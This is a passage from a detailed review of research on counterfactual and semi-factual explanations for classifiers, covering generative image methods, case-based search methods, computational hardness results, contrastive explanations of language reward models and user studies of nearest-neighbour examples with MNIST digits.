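|---|---|---|
| PIECE, starting points found in advance | 25.7 | 0.742 |
| PIECE, starting points found during the test | 126.2 | 0.562 |
| CVC | 0.114 | 0.735 |

The drop from 0.742 to 0.562 comes entirely from the first step. Zhao and colleagues wrote the slower search themselves from the equation in the PIECE paper. They note that better search methods exist, so in practice PIECE would probably fall between the two rows.

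CVC replaces the GAN with two autoencoders. The first turns an image s into a list of features, f(s), and can turn such a list back into an image with a decoder, f′. The second learns how the features of one class typically differ from those of another. To turn a 3 into a 5, CVC generates several candidate 5s by applying typical 3-to-5 differences to the query. It picks the candidate closest to the query as a guide, t, and blends the two:

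new image = f′((1 − λ) · f(s) + λ · f(t))

The result is the query when λ is 0 and the guide when λ is 1. The classifier's prediction changes somewhere in between, so one sweep of λ can produce both a semi-factual and a counterfactual. The method runs over 200 times as fast as PIECE, which is fast enough for interactive use.

Zhao and colleagues count it as an advantage that CVC works with any classifier, because it does not need the classifier's weights. This also makes CVC weaker as an explanation, because at a fixed λ (they found that 0.5 worked well for displaying results) the formula uses the classifier only to name the two classes. Two networks that switch from 3 to 5 at different points would get the same image. To explain a particular network, CVC has to query it at different values of λ and find where its prediction changes. Zhao and colleagues also warn that their simple autoencoder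 may not produce plausible images at higher resolution.

Vats, Mohammed and colleagues (2023) did check the classifier's output along the way in *This changes to that*, a study of images from swallowable cameras. They trained StyleGAN2, a more powerful GAN, on about 200,000 images of the gut and looked for directions in the generator's internal space that corresponded to signs of ulcerative colitis, such as inflammation. A doctor supplied typical images to help identify these directions. Moving a query image along one direction produces a series of pictures with less and less inflammation, and the classifier scores each one. In one published series, the probability of "abnormal" falls from 0.94 to 0.78, then 0.48, then 0.08. The picture at 0.78 is the semi-factual because it is the last one above 0.5, and the picture at 0.48 is the counterfactual.

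A doctor can see what has changed because only one clinical sign is meant to change at a time. However, training the generator took 30 days, and most of the images came from only ten patients, so it may have learned little about how colitis looks in other people. The paper's numerical comparison covers the saliency maps that accompany the pictures, but not the pictures themselves.

*Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) describes a relative of the semi-factual called an alterfactual, which keeps the classifier's prediction the same by changing only features that are irrelevant to the classifier. A semi-factual moves towards the decision boundary, while an alterfactual changes the image as much as possible but stays at the same distance from the boundary. For a classifier that separates ankle boots from sneakers, an alterfactual might change the colour of a boot or the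 width of its shaft. Mertes and colleagues trained a GAN to generate these images, with the classifier's predictions as part of its objective, and 96.2% of its alterfactuals kept the original class. When they trained the same design to produce counterfactuals, which are meant to change the class, only 87.7% did so.

### Diffusion models

Most recent work on counterfactual images uses diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can produce a new picture by starting with pure noise and cleaning it up step by step. To make a counterfactual, the program adds only enough noise to blur the details of the query. It then removes the noise while pushing the image towards the target class. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, a 2026 paper, derives the push from Bayes' rule. If x is the image and y the target class, then

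∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The first term on the right comes from the diffusion model and points towards realistic images. The second comes from a classifier and points towards the target class.

The classifier in this formula must work on noisy images, but the classifier being explained has usually been trained only on clean ones. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), at the Technical University of Denmark, describe two existing ways around this in *FiRe*. DiME, the first diffusion method for counterfactual images, fully denoises the image at every step before passing it to the classifier, which is slow. FastDiME estimates the clean image in a single step, which is faster but gives the classifier a worse image. Timing is also a problem. Early on, when the image is very noisy, the model can make large changes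 but cannot confine them to one area. Later it can confine them, but may no longer be able to change the image enough.

FiRe keeps the noise at one intermediate level. It edits the noisy image repeatedly, uses a separate model to predict the clean version in one step, and stops once the classifier's confidence in the target class is high enough. On photographs of faces, it made 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as *MaskDiME* (2026), an earlier method from the same group that limits changes to the regions the classifier responds to. Zeng and colleagues also tested FiRe on removing pacemakers from chest X-rays. Such tests matter because a network can learn to use a visible device as a shortcut to a diagnosis.

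*CLEAR*, also from 2026 and by the same group, compares older and newer generators on five tasks, two with faces and three with pairs of animals. The table below covers two of them, changing whether a classifier detects a smile and turning sorrel horses into zebras and back. FID measures realism by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. DiVE is an early method based on an autoencoder, STEEX uses a GAN, and RCSB is a diffusion method that edits only a selected region.

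| Method | Smile: FID | Smile: answers changed | Horse/zebra: FID | Horse/zebra: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVE | 107.0 | – | – | – |
| STEEX | 21.9 | – | – | – |
| DiME | 18.1 | 97.0% | 222.9 | 0.0% |
| RCSB | 3.04 | 98.9% | 8.0 | 94.7% |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 99.4% | 32.5 | 99.7% |
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 99.6% | 24.3 | 99.9% |

Methods have improved greatly since DiVE, including on photographs far more complex than MNIST digits. But success on one task can be a poor guide to success on another, since DiME changed 97% of answers about smiles and none about zebras.

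Some of the gain in realism comes from changing less of the picture. CLEAR copies back the original pixels outside the edited region, and for smiles it starts that region from the 5% of pixels that matter most to the classifier. A face that is mostly the original photograph will naturally look real. Without this copying, FID on the smile task rose from 2.18 to 3.52, which is still low, so copying explains only part of the result. An explanation should leave irrelevant parts alone, but doing so makes FID a weaker test of whether the new mouth looks right.

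These methods aim to change the classifier's prediction. In principle, the last image before the prediction changes could serve as a semi-factual, as it does for PIECE. Semi-factual research has been slower to adopt the new generators, and *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) still presents PIECE and the class-to-class autoencoder as methods for producing semi-factuals.

### How much of the picture comes from the generator?

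In every method since PIECE in this line of work, the classifier determines how the image should change, but a second network, with its own training data and biases, generates the result. If a counterfactual brain scan has a round, bright tumour, that may be because the classifier responds to round, bright patches or because the generator has learned to draw tumours that way. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that such methods explain "one black-box model using another".

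CLEAR shows how the generator and the classifier can conflict. It uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion in which the generator computes a direction of travel, v, at each step. The classifier adds a second vector, u. CLEAR splits u into a part that directly opposes v and a part at right angles to it, and weakens only the opposing part. For example, if v is (1, 0) and u is (−0.1, 1), the opposing part is (−0.1, 0), and CLEAR would reduce it by about a fifth.

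Opposition between the two networks was common in all the tasks and became more frequent towards the end of generation, when one might expect them to agree. The way CLEAR resolves this opposition affects the explanation. Leaving the opposing part at full strength made the smile edits alter more facial attributes, 2.16 on average instead of 1.30. When the opposing part was removed, the share of edits that changed the classifier's answer fell from 99.6% to 95.6%. All these runs used the same classifier, so the pictures differed because of how much weight the generator got.

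Kelly and colleagues avoid the problem by using no generator, and their method is closer to case-based reasoning. For a scan classified as healthy, it retrieves the most similar scan classified as diseased, along with the smallest set of pixels that accounts for that classification. It then marks a small rectangle on the healthy scan and shifts the pixel values inside it, step by step, towards the retrieved ones. If the classification does not change, it tries a larger rectangle.

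They tested the new method on 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions, against a GAN and a diffusion model built for medical counterfactuals. A counterfactual counted as a success only if it changed the classifier's answer and stayed within a set distance of the original image. At a strict limit, the best version of the new method succeeded on 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images. The diffusion model also changed the classifier's answers, but it altered the brain scans much more. The GAN's images were unusually similar to one another, which suggests that it had learned one way to change the answer and applied it to every patient. At looser limits on the skin images, both generators succeeded more often than the new method. The scoring favours methods that stop at the first small change that works, and it does not measure whether the result looks like a disease.

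Kelly and colleagues argue that a counterfactual image need not look realistic. Someone auditing a classifier wants to know what it will accept as a tumour. If a faint grey smudge is enough, that is an important defect, and a generator that draws only realistic tumours would hide it. On this view, even an invisible change that makes the classifier label a 9 as a 4 is informative, because it shows an engineer how fragile the classifier is. PIECE was built for someone who wants to understand an ordinary decision and would learn nothing from two 9s that look identical. Kelly and colleagues leave the question of whether clinicians find their images useful to future work.

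## What makes a semi-factual good, and how are the best ones found?

A bank that refuses a loan of €20,000 could tell the applicant, "Even if you had asked for €19,900, we would still have refused." This semi-factual is valid but rules out almost nothing. The applicant learns more from "Even if you had asked for €14,100", which rules out a much larger cut. Methods for semi-factuals therefore usually look for the largest change that leaves the outcome the same. Counterfactuals are more helpful when the change is small. If asking for €13,900 would get the loan, there is no point in advising the applicant to ask for €5,000, so methods for counterfactuals usually look for the smallest change that alters the outcome.

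When only the loan amount can change, the counterfactual and semi-factual searches end at the same point on the decision boundary. When several features can change, the searches can end at different points, because the counterfactual search follows the direction in which the boundary is nearest and the semi-factual search follows one in which it is far away. For example, an applicant might succeed by cutting the request by only €6,100, but still be refused if they instead had twice the income.

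### A stronger case than the nearest neighbour

An a fortiori argument supports a claim about one case by showing that it holds in another case where it is harder to accept. Aryal and Keane trace the use of such arguments to explain automated decisions to work by Dónal Doyle and colleagues in 2004. Suppose a program advises a hospital to discharge a patient with a moderate temperature. An earlier patient who was discharged with the same temperature gives the advice some support, but one who was discharged with a much higher temperature gives it more.

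Doyle's program retrieved the nearest neighbours and re-ranked them using utility scores for how convincing a difference in each feature would be. Someone had to write these scores by hand for every feature and class, and the researchers had to revise them halfway through one of their user studies.

Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, agreed that the nearest neighbour is often a poor explanation, but they did not use handwritten scores. Their method fits a logistic regression, a simple model that outputs a probability, to the cases around the query. It then shows the neighbour from the query's class that is closest to the decision boundary. Suppose four refused loan applicants near the query have estimated refusal probabilities of 0.97, 0.91, 0.78 and 0.56. The method would show the applicant at 0.56, who came closest to getting a loan. In a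 user test, people were more satisfied with these cases than with ordinary nearest neighbours, and more confident in them.

A semi-factual helps justify a decision only if it had a better chance of the opposite outcome than the query did. For example, refusing an applicant who asked for €200,000 does nothing to justify refusing one who asked for €20,000, even though the two cases are very far apart. Logistic regression meets this condition because it ranks cases by probability instead of distance. Some later methods rank by distance, so they don't ensure that the condition is met.

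### Criteria that pull against one another

In their 2023 survey, Aryal and Keane drew up six criteria for a good semi-factual:

1. It changes some facts about the query but not the outcome.
2. It changes few features, ideally only one.
3. The changed case is plausible, and the feature is one that could really change.
4. People find it convincing, even if they expected the change to alter the outcome.
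5. People who accept it revise their view of what the feature causes.
6. It does not mislead. For example, the unchanged outcome should survive small disturbances and should not depend on subtle interactions with features that the explanation leaves out.

Aryal and Keane doubt that any current method meets all six criteria. A program can check the first three, but the fourth and fifth depend on how people react. The fifth comes from experiments that Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne published in 2002. In a scenario of the kind they used, Philip has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. People saw his choice of dessert as less of a cause when they read that he would have reacted even if he had chosen the banana split, and as more of a cause when they read that he would have been fine without the sundae.

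This effect makes a large change persuasive but risky. An applicant who hears that even €14,100 would have been too much may conclude that the amount doesn't matter and give up, although €13,900 would have succeeded. The semi-factual can therefore mislead the applicant even though it is true and marks the boundary almost exactly.

### The farthest case, or the one next to the boundary

Aryal and Keane also proposed a simple method of their own, called Most Distant Neighbour (MDN). It takes each feature in turn as the key feature and looks for a real case from the query's class that differs greatly on that feature but matches on the others. Each candidate gets a score:

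score = (matching features ÷ all features) + (difference on the key feature ÷ largest such difference)

Two numbers count as matching if they differ by less than 20% of the feature's standard deviation. The program shows the case with the highest score for any key feature.

Suppose loan applications have five features. Case A matches the query on four of them and differs on the loan amount by 30% of the largest difference, so it scores 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. Case B matches on only one feature but has the largest difference in loan amount, so it scores 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 and MDN chooses it. Case B is a poor explanation because its refusal might be due to any of the other three differences. This problem appeared in the 2023 tests, where every case that MDN chose on three of the seven datasets differed from its query in more than two features. Aryal and Keane later divided the score by the number of features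 that do not match, which leaves case A at 1.1 and lowers case B to 0.3.

In those tests MDN came first on three of six measures, ahead of the 2009 local method and three versions of an older one called KLEOR. However, two of those three measures were of how far the chosen case was from the query, and the third was the score that MDN maximises. MDN also searches both above and below the query's value without checking which side the boundary is on, so it could pick the refused request for €200,000.

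Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, used the boundary to direct the search. Their method first finds the query's nearest unlike neighbour, the closest real case with a different outcome. For a refused applicant, this is the most similar applicant who got a loan. KLEOR then looks for a refused applicant between the two, and its three versions define "between" differently:

- *Sim-Miss* takes the refused applicant most similar to the successful one. If the boundary is irregular, this person may lie well beyond the successful applicant and have little in common with the query.
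- *Global-Sim* adds a condition: the chosen case must be more similar to the query than the successful applicant is.
- *Attr-Sim* makes this comparison feature by feature and favours cases that pass it on as many features as possible.

In tests on one dataset, each version found a semi-factual for most queries, and Sim-Miss did so most often. People thought the cases from Sim-Miss and Attr-Sim were as good as those from Doyle's method, which needed handwritten scores.

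### Does the search need a counterfactual?

KLEOR needs a counterfactual before it can find a semi-factual, because its nearest unlike neighbour is a counterfactual. PIECE also depends on one, since it moves an image towards the other class and stops just before reaching it. MDN does not use the other class at all. *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* (Aryal and Keane, 2024) tested whether counterfactuals are necessary as guides by comparing four methods that use them with four that do not.

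The guided methods were KLEOR, PIECE, Zhao and colleagues' class-to-class autoencoder (C2C-VAE), and DiCE, a popular program for generating several counterfactuals at once, which the researchers adapted to keep the original class. The unguided ones were MDN with its revised score, the 2009 local method, DSER, which explains why a model declines to make a prediction, and S-GEN, which looks for changes that would benefit the person. The researchers ran all eight on seven public datasets, covering income, blood alcohol, diabetes and four kinds of lending. They used five metrics:

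- *Distance* from the query to the semi-factual (higher is better).
- *Plausibility*, measured as the distance to the nearest training case (lower is better).
- *Confusability*, or how easily the semi-factual could pass for a member of the other class (lower is better).
- *Robustness*, or how little the semi-factual moves when the query changes slightly (higher is better).
- *Sparsity*, which is one divided by the number of changed features (higher is better).

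The table gives the results for loans from Lending Club, an online lender, with all scores scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Guided? | Distance ↑ | Plausibility ↓ | Confusability ↓ | Robustness ↑ | Sparsity ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDN | No | 0.285 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.905 | 0.35 |
| Local method | No | 0.152 | 0.037 | 0.688 | 0.942 | 0.17 |
| DSER | No | 0.035 | 0.045 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.85 |
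| S-GEN | No | 0.230 | 0.038 | 0.910 | 0.626 | 0.21 |
| C2C-VAE | Yes | 0.361 | 0.024 | 0.869 | 1 | 0.13 |
| DiCE | Yes | 0.498 | 0.228 | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.70 |
| KLEOR | Yes | 0.151 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.26 |
| PIECE | Yes | 0.135 | 0.046 | 0.978 | 0.939 | 0.96 |

MDN had the best average rank across all seven datasets, followed by C2C-VAE and the local method. Methods guided by a counterfactual alternated with unguided methods down the ranking. Aryal and Keane conclude that a counterfactual guide is not needed to find the best semi-factuals.

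No method did well on every measure. MDN came first on confusability but only fourth on distance. C2C-VAE came first on robustness and second on distance, but its semi-factuals were so far from the query that they were easy to mistake for the other class, and it changed more features than any other method. KLEOR had the lowest robustness on six of the seven datasets, probably because a small change to the query can change the nearest unlike neighbour it uses. DSER changed few features, but its semi-factuals were the closest to the query on every dataset.

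The test shows that a method can do well without a guide, but not how much a guide helps, because the eight methods differ in many other ways. Running the same method with and without a guide would measure that effect. The ranking also weights the five metrics equally, and someone who cared mainly about distance would not choose MDN.

### Better terms for someone already accepted

A semi-factual that explains a loan refusal leaves the applicant without a loan and rules out one way of getting it. Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, instead start with people whose applications succeeded and ask what better terms the bank would still have accepted. A successful applicant might learn, for instance, that the bank would still lend with half the down payment.

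The S-GEN algorithm looks for the largest gain, meaning the benefit to the person from making a change. Suppose a borrower wants to spend more time with family. If the bank would approve the loan either way, working fewer hours is a positive gain and working longer hours is a negative one. Measuring gain lets the search favor the first change over the second, which distance alone can't do. However, someone has to specify for each person which changes count as gains.

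Gain can also include the side effects of a change. If a borrower's income falls, the ratio of debt to income rises. When S-GEN has a causal model of how the features affect one another, it measures the gain after these effects. For a set of suggestions, it maximises

average of (plausibility × gain) + γ · diversity

where γ sets the weight given to offering different kinds of suggestion. Multiplying plausibility by gain prevents an unrealistic suggestion from winning on gain alone. A gain of 10 with a plausibility of 0.1 counts for 1, while a gain of 4 with a plausibility of 0.8 counts for 3.2. Adding the two numbers would have put the unrealistic suggestion first.

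S-GEN also requires each suggestion to be robust, meaning that cases close to it must be acceptable too. For example, a borrower who hears that the bank would lend three times as much may need six months to find a bigger house. The offer should still hold if the borrower takes out a credit card in the meantime.

Kenny and Huang tested a version of S-GEN without a causal model on three datasets, two about loans and one about breast cancer. It beat adapted versions of DiCE, PIECE and DSER on gain, plausibility, robustness and diversity, whether it made one suggestion or ten. But this version measures gain as distance from the original case, within the permitted changes, so the result does not show that its suggestions would benefit people more. In Aryal and Keane's later comparison, which did not score gain, S-GEN ranked outside the top three.

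On census data about income, S-GEN's average gain rose from 0.055 to 0.063 when it used a causal model to account for side effects. In the causal tests, 87% of its suggestions passed a robustness check, compared with 54% and 7% for two other methods. However, reliable causal models are rare.

Kenny and Huang expect banks to be reluctant to give such explanations, because larger down payments lower the banks' risk. The two researchers see disclosure as a matter of fairness. In their small user study, participants rated semi-factuals as more useful than counterfactuals for accepted loans. A bank has a different incentive when a semi-factual suggests borrowing more, since larger loans earn more interest and the explanation could serve as a sales pitch.

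### Why the answer stays the same

*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, a March 2026 paper by Aryal and Keane, uses a request for a larger loan as its main example. Mark has a credit score of 550 and gets a loan of $20,000. His friend Mary, who has a score of 300, asked for $70,000 and was refused, so he assumes that he could not have borrowed much more. The model would also refuse Mark at $70,000, but an ordinary semi-factual would tell him that he would have been approved even if he had asked for $65,000. The Informative Semi-Factual method (ISF) adds that this is because his credit score is good enough.

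ISF treats one feature at a time as the key feature, k. For a query q, it searches for a case x with two objectives:

- maximise |x(k) − q(k)|, the change in the key feature
- minimise the sum of |x(i) − q(i)| over all the other features

It also has two constraints. The model must give the same answer for x as for q, and x must be about as probable as typical real cases, meaning that the logarithm of its estimated probability must lie within 1.5 standard deviations of the average. The two objectives conflict, so the program, a genetic algorithm, keeps a set of cases that balance them differently.

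To find the reason, ISF follows a straight line from the query to each candidate and creates ten cases along it. It then splits each case's prediction into contributions from the features with SHAP, a widely used method. As Mark's loan grows from $20,000 to $65,000, the loan amount contributes less and less to keeping him in the accepted class. His credit score stays at 550 but contributes more. Aryal and Keane call this a seesaw pattern, and they call the feature whose contribution rises the hidden feature.

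ISF scores each trend from −1 (a steady fall) to 1 (a steady rise). The key feature's trend must be below −0.3. ISF selects the semi-factual with the strongest fall, and its explanation names the feature with the strongest rise.

Aryal and Keane had already found the pattern in semi-factuals that weren't designed to have it. They pooled the output of the eight methods from their 2024 test, took the best semi-factual for each query, and sampled 10,300 of these. The pattern appeared in 9,175 (89%), with a range of 86% to 92% across the seven datasets.

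This pattern is less surprising than it sounds, because pushing a feature towards the decision boundary will usually make it contribute less to the current class. The other half of the pattern requires only one other feature's contribution to rise, and the trend score measures how steadily it rises but not how far, so a tiny rise can score 1. If chance were the whole explanation, the pattern should be more common in data with more features, but it appeared in 90% of cases from the blood alcohol data, which has 5 features, and in 88% from the credit card data, which has 23. Without a comparison with poor semi-factuals, which is missing, the 89% figure cannot show that the pattern distinguishes good semi-factuals from poor ones.

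Aryal and Keane then ran ISF on all 38,223 cases in five of the datasets. Nearly 100% of its semi-factuals showed the pattern on four datasets, and on all five the share was higher than among the best semi-factuals from earlier methods. ISF selects for this pattern, so its results on the other metrics are more telling. It beat the earlier methods on sparsity and confusability for every dataset, and on distance and plausibility for most. The comparison left out robustness, the fifth metric from 2024. ISF also becomes slow when there are many features.

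It is also unclear what the hidden feature explains. ISF uses only SHAP's main effect, which is a feature's own contribution, excluding its interactions with other features. If Mark's credit score never changes, its main effect should hardly change either. Under SHAP's formula, it stays exactly constant unless the model combines three or more features at once. Part of the rise might therefore come from small shifts in the hidden feature itself, which ISF discourages but allows.

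In 2023, Aryal and Keane wanted semi-factuals whose outcome did not depend on subtle interactions with other features. By 2026, they argued that a semi-factual prompts people to look for such factors, and that a good explanation should name one. Participants generally preferred explanations that included the reason, but including it can disclose information a bank would rather keep private. In one explanation shown to participants, a rejected applicant was told that asking for $1,397 instead of $14,318 would not have helped because the applicant was 57.

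### How hard is it to find the largest change?

None of these methods guarantees that its semi-factual makes the largest possible change. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2025), in *Even-if Explanations*, studied how much computation such a guarantee would take. They considered models with yes-or-no features and asked whether at least k features can change without altering the model's answer.

In their main example, a company's model gives each job applicant a score of

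1 − 2·(part-time) + 2·(asks for under $5,000 a month) + 0·(on-site)

and approves anyone with a score of zero or more. An applicant who wants a full-time, on-site job for under $5,000 scores 3. To find the largest change, the program sorts the features by how much each switch would lower the score, and makes the cheapest switches first. Switching to remote work costs nothing. Asking for a higher salary costs 2 and leaves a score of 1. Going part-time as well would bring the score to −1, so the maximum is two changes. The applicant could also have kept the low salary and asked for part-time, remote work.

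This shortcut works for any linear model, so the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features (polynomial time). Decision trees are also easy, because the program can freely switch all the features that a path leading to the same answer does not test. The result extends to free binary decision diagrams, which are like trees whose branches can rejoin.

For neural networks with at least one hidden layer, the problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none can. With 30 yes-or-no features, checking every combination would mean running the network about a billion times. Likewise, finding a counterfactual with the smallest change that alters the answer is easy for linear models and trees but NP-complete for networks.

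Alfano and colleagues conclude that linear models and trees are strictly more interpretable than networks. But they define interpretability by how much computation it takes to answer such questions, and a linear model with ten thousand features would count as interpretable even though a person could not read it. They also let users rank the features they would most like to change, so the job applicant can ask for the higher salary before part-time work. With one such ranking, the best semi-factual is still easy to find for linear models and trees.

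How hard a semi-factual is to compute also depends on how one defines it. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reports that researchers have no generally accepted formal definition. Some look for the smallest set of features that fixes the model's answer whatever values the other features take. This problem is NP-complete for binary decision diagrams, and for neural networks it belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still.

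Artelt and colleagues also proved that even approximately optimal counterfactuals can be hard to find. For networks with one hidden layer and yes-or-no inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a counterfactual within even an exponentially large factor of the best one, unless every NP problem can be solved in polynomial time. Nobody has established whether the same is true of semi-factuals. Artelt and colleagues suggest that researchers look for a useful explanation instead of insisting on the best one.

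These results describe the worst case, mostly for yes-or-no features. They matter less for semi-factuals that change a single feature, which Aryal and Keane consider ideal, because the difficulty comes from the number of combinations when several features change together. To find out how much Mark could borrow, for example, a program can try loan amounts in steps of $1,000.

### Semi-factuals for language reward models

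A language reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers use these scores to train chatbots to respond in ways that people prefer. One score means little by itself, but comparing the scores of two responses to the same prompt shows which one the model rates higher. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) treat this comparison as a classification with two possible answers, so that they can explain it with counterfactuals and semi-factuals.

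Their method prompts GPT-4o to rewrite the preferred response 15 times, making it worse in one respect each time, such as clarity, correctness or harmlessness. It also prompts for 15 improved versions of the rejected response. The reward model then compares each worsened version with the original rejected response, and each improved version with the original preferred one. If its preference flips, the rewrite is a counterfactual, and if not, it is a semi-factual. The semi-factuals suggest which qualities mattered less, but the method does not search for the largest change that leaves the preference the same.

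The researchers tested the method on three reward models and three human preference datasets. The table shows the share of comparisons for which the method found at least one explanation of each kind for both responses.

| Data | Counterfactuals | Semi-factuals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69% | 90% |
| Helpfulness | 80% | 74% |
| HelpSteer2 (longer responses) | 33% | 84% |

Two simpler ways of rewriting the responses found counterfactuals in at most 26% of comparisons. They seldom improved the rejected response enough for it to win.

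Jiang and colleagues counted how often each kind of rewrite flips a reward model's preference to see what the model is sensitive to. On the harmlessness data, one of the three models stood out for its sensitivity to harmful content. It was also the only one trained on that data, which suggests that the method detects real differences.

In one comparison, two of the reward models preferred a response that refused to reveal private details about a phone number. Making this response less appropriate, less relevant or less assertive was enough to flip the preference of the model without harmlessness training, but the other model kept its preference through all three changes. Both models originally made the same choice, so only the rewrites showed that the second model's preference for protecting privacy was firmer.

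Some semi-factuals revealed faults. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, the model trained for harmlessness correctly preferred a response that avoided the question. Rewriting that response to be disrespectful to the user raised its score, when it should have lowered it. Because the preference did not flip, the method classifies this rewrite as a semi-factual, along with rewrites that lowered the score a little. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of rewrite need separate categories. They found the same preference for disrespectful answers in two larger reward models with 8 billion parameters.

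## What did the MNIST experiments find about examples, errors and trust?

The Dublin group's main test of how nearest-neighbour examples affect people was three experiments with handwritten digits. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports all three, and *Play MNIST For Me!* covers the second and third. The researchers varied whether people saw neighbours and, in the last two experiments, how many of the classifier's answers were wrong. Seeing neighbours made wrong answers seem slightly less wrong to people but did not change their trust in the classifier, which fell when they saw more errors.

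### What participants saw and rated

Participants saw a handwritten digit with the network's label and judged whether the label was right, a task the group calls "classifier debugging". In the explanation condition, they also saw the digit's three nearest neighbours from the training data, chosen by COLE-HP, the method that compares cases by their feature contributions.

In the second and third experiments, the control group saw unrelated digits instead, so both groups had extra pictures to look at but only one group's were relevant to the answer. However, control participants who took the unrelated digits for the program's reasons might have thought the program was badly broken, and rated its errors more harshly than people who saw no extra digits. This could account for some of the difference between the groups. Adding a group that sees only the query would separate the effect of the unrelated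 digits from that of the relevant examples.

Participants rated the correctness and reasonableness of individual answers and of the system as a whole. They also filled in two questionnaires from Hoffman and colleagues, one on trust and one on satisfaction. Each has eight statements, which people rate from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The trust statements include that the tool works well, that its outputs are predictable and that it does the task better than a novice would. The satisfaction statements are about the explanation, such as whether it has enough detail and whether it shows how accurate the tool is.

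| Experiment | Images per person | Displayed error rate | Wrong answers per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Second (165 people) | 30 | 3%, 30% or 60% | 1, 9 or 18 |
| Third (184 people) | 25 | 4%, 12%, 20% or 28% | 1, 3, 5 or 7 |

The researchers set these error rates by choosing which of the network's answers to show. Only the 3% and 4% conditions resemble what a user of a working digit classifier would see.

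### Wrong answers looked slightly less wrong

In the second experiment, people who saw neighbours rated the correctness of wrong answers at 1.82 out of 5 on average, against 1.62 in the control group. In the third, the averages were 1.40 and 1.24. Neighbours made no difference to the ratings of right answers. *Play MNIST For Me!* says the errors seemed "more correct", while the 2021 article calls them "less incorrect". The second phrase fits better because all four averages are in the bottom quarter of the scale, so people on average still recognized the errors as errors.

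The differences of 0.20 and 0.16 are about 5% and 4% of the scale's range. A difference of 0.20 could arise if one rating in five rose by a point, perhaps because some people were slightly less sure that the answer was wrong. It could also arise if one rating in twenty jumped from 1 to 5, which would mean seeing the neighbours had occasionally led someone to accept a wrong answer completely. The second possibility would matter much more in practice, but the averages are consistent with either.

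Ford and Keane's later experiment (2022) suggests that people accept wrong answers outright often enough to matter. All the participants saw neighbours, and they gave wrong MNIST answers an average rating of 2.15. Ford and Keane counted a rating of 1 or 2 as spotting an error and 4 or 5 as accepting the answer. By this count, people spotted only 77% of the MNIST errors. The percentages seem to leave out neutral ratings, since the total for right answers is 1,144, while 96 people rating 12 images each would give 1,152. If so, people accepted the wrong answer in the other 23%, and the low average combines many firm rejections with a substantial minority of acceptances. Ford and Keane had no group without neighbours, so some or all of these acceptances might have happened anyway, for instance because the digits were hard to read.

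The lack of any effect on right answers is easier to explain. In the same 2022 study, right MNIST answers had an average rating of 4.8, which left almost no room for neighbours to raise it. People spent about 15 seconds on each wrong answer and under 12 on each right one, but they rated the neighbours as more helpful for right answers (4.77) than for wrong ones (3.49). Ford and Keane suggest that people may call an explanation helpful simply because the answer is easy to recognize as correct.

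### Does a neighbour explain an error or excuse it?

Suppose participants see a 6 that the network has labelled 0, next to three zeros that each have something like a stem. One participant might still see a 6 but understand that the network mislabelled it because its training data included similar zeros, which teaches them something about the classifier. Another might wonder whether the digit is a 0 after all, and so come closer to accepting the network's mistake.

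In principle, the correctness rating should distinguish between these two people. Learning why an answer is wrong does not make it less wrong, so the first participant should still give it a 1, but might now rate it as more reasonable. The finding that the Dublin group has carried forward is about correctness ratings, which understanding alone should not change. However, people do not always use scales so strictly, and some may have given a 2 out of sympathy for an understandable mistake.

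The neighbours don't justify a higher rating either, because COLE-HP tends to find similar-looking digits from the predicted class whether the prediction is right or wrong. An exception is a digit so badly written that its official label is doubtful. If the neighbours make someone notice that a digit labelled 6 could be a 0, a less severe rating is sensible.

*Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), from a separate group at Johns Hopkins University, tested both possibilities more directly. In the study, 149 people looked at 60 photographs in three blocks of 20. For each photograph, they said whether it was about baseball, predicted whether a classifier would label it as baseball, and then learned the classifier's answer. In half of the design, the second and third blocks also showed each photograph's four nearest neighbours, according to the classifier's features,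 while the control group continued to see single photographs.

The neighbours improved people's predictions. In the last block, those who saw neighbours predicted the classifier's answer correctly for 14.3 photographs out of 20 on average, compared with 12.8 in the control group. The two groups had been about equal in the first block. But the classifier was right on 14 photographs in every block, so someone who always expected it to be right would have scored 14, which is more than the control group and only slightly less than the group that saw neighbours.

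Participants seem to have treated the neighbours as votes. They did better when more of the neighbours belonged to the class the classifier was going to choose. People can predict a classifier's answers this way without understanding what in the photograph led to them. Those who saw neighbours did show some signs of deeper interest, as they wrote more comments about the classifier, while the control group wrote more about details of the photographs.

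The neighbours also made people worse at recognizing baseball. Before seeing any neighbours, the experimental group labelled 98.9% of the photographs correctly. With neighbours, its accuracy fell to 92.4% in the second block and 93.4% in the third, while the control group's stayed at about 98%. People gave these labels before the classifier's answer appeared, so the neighbours alone were enough to change them.

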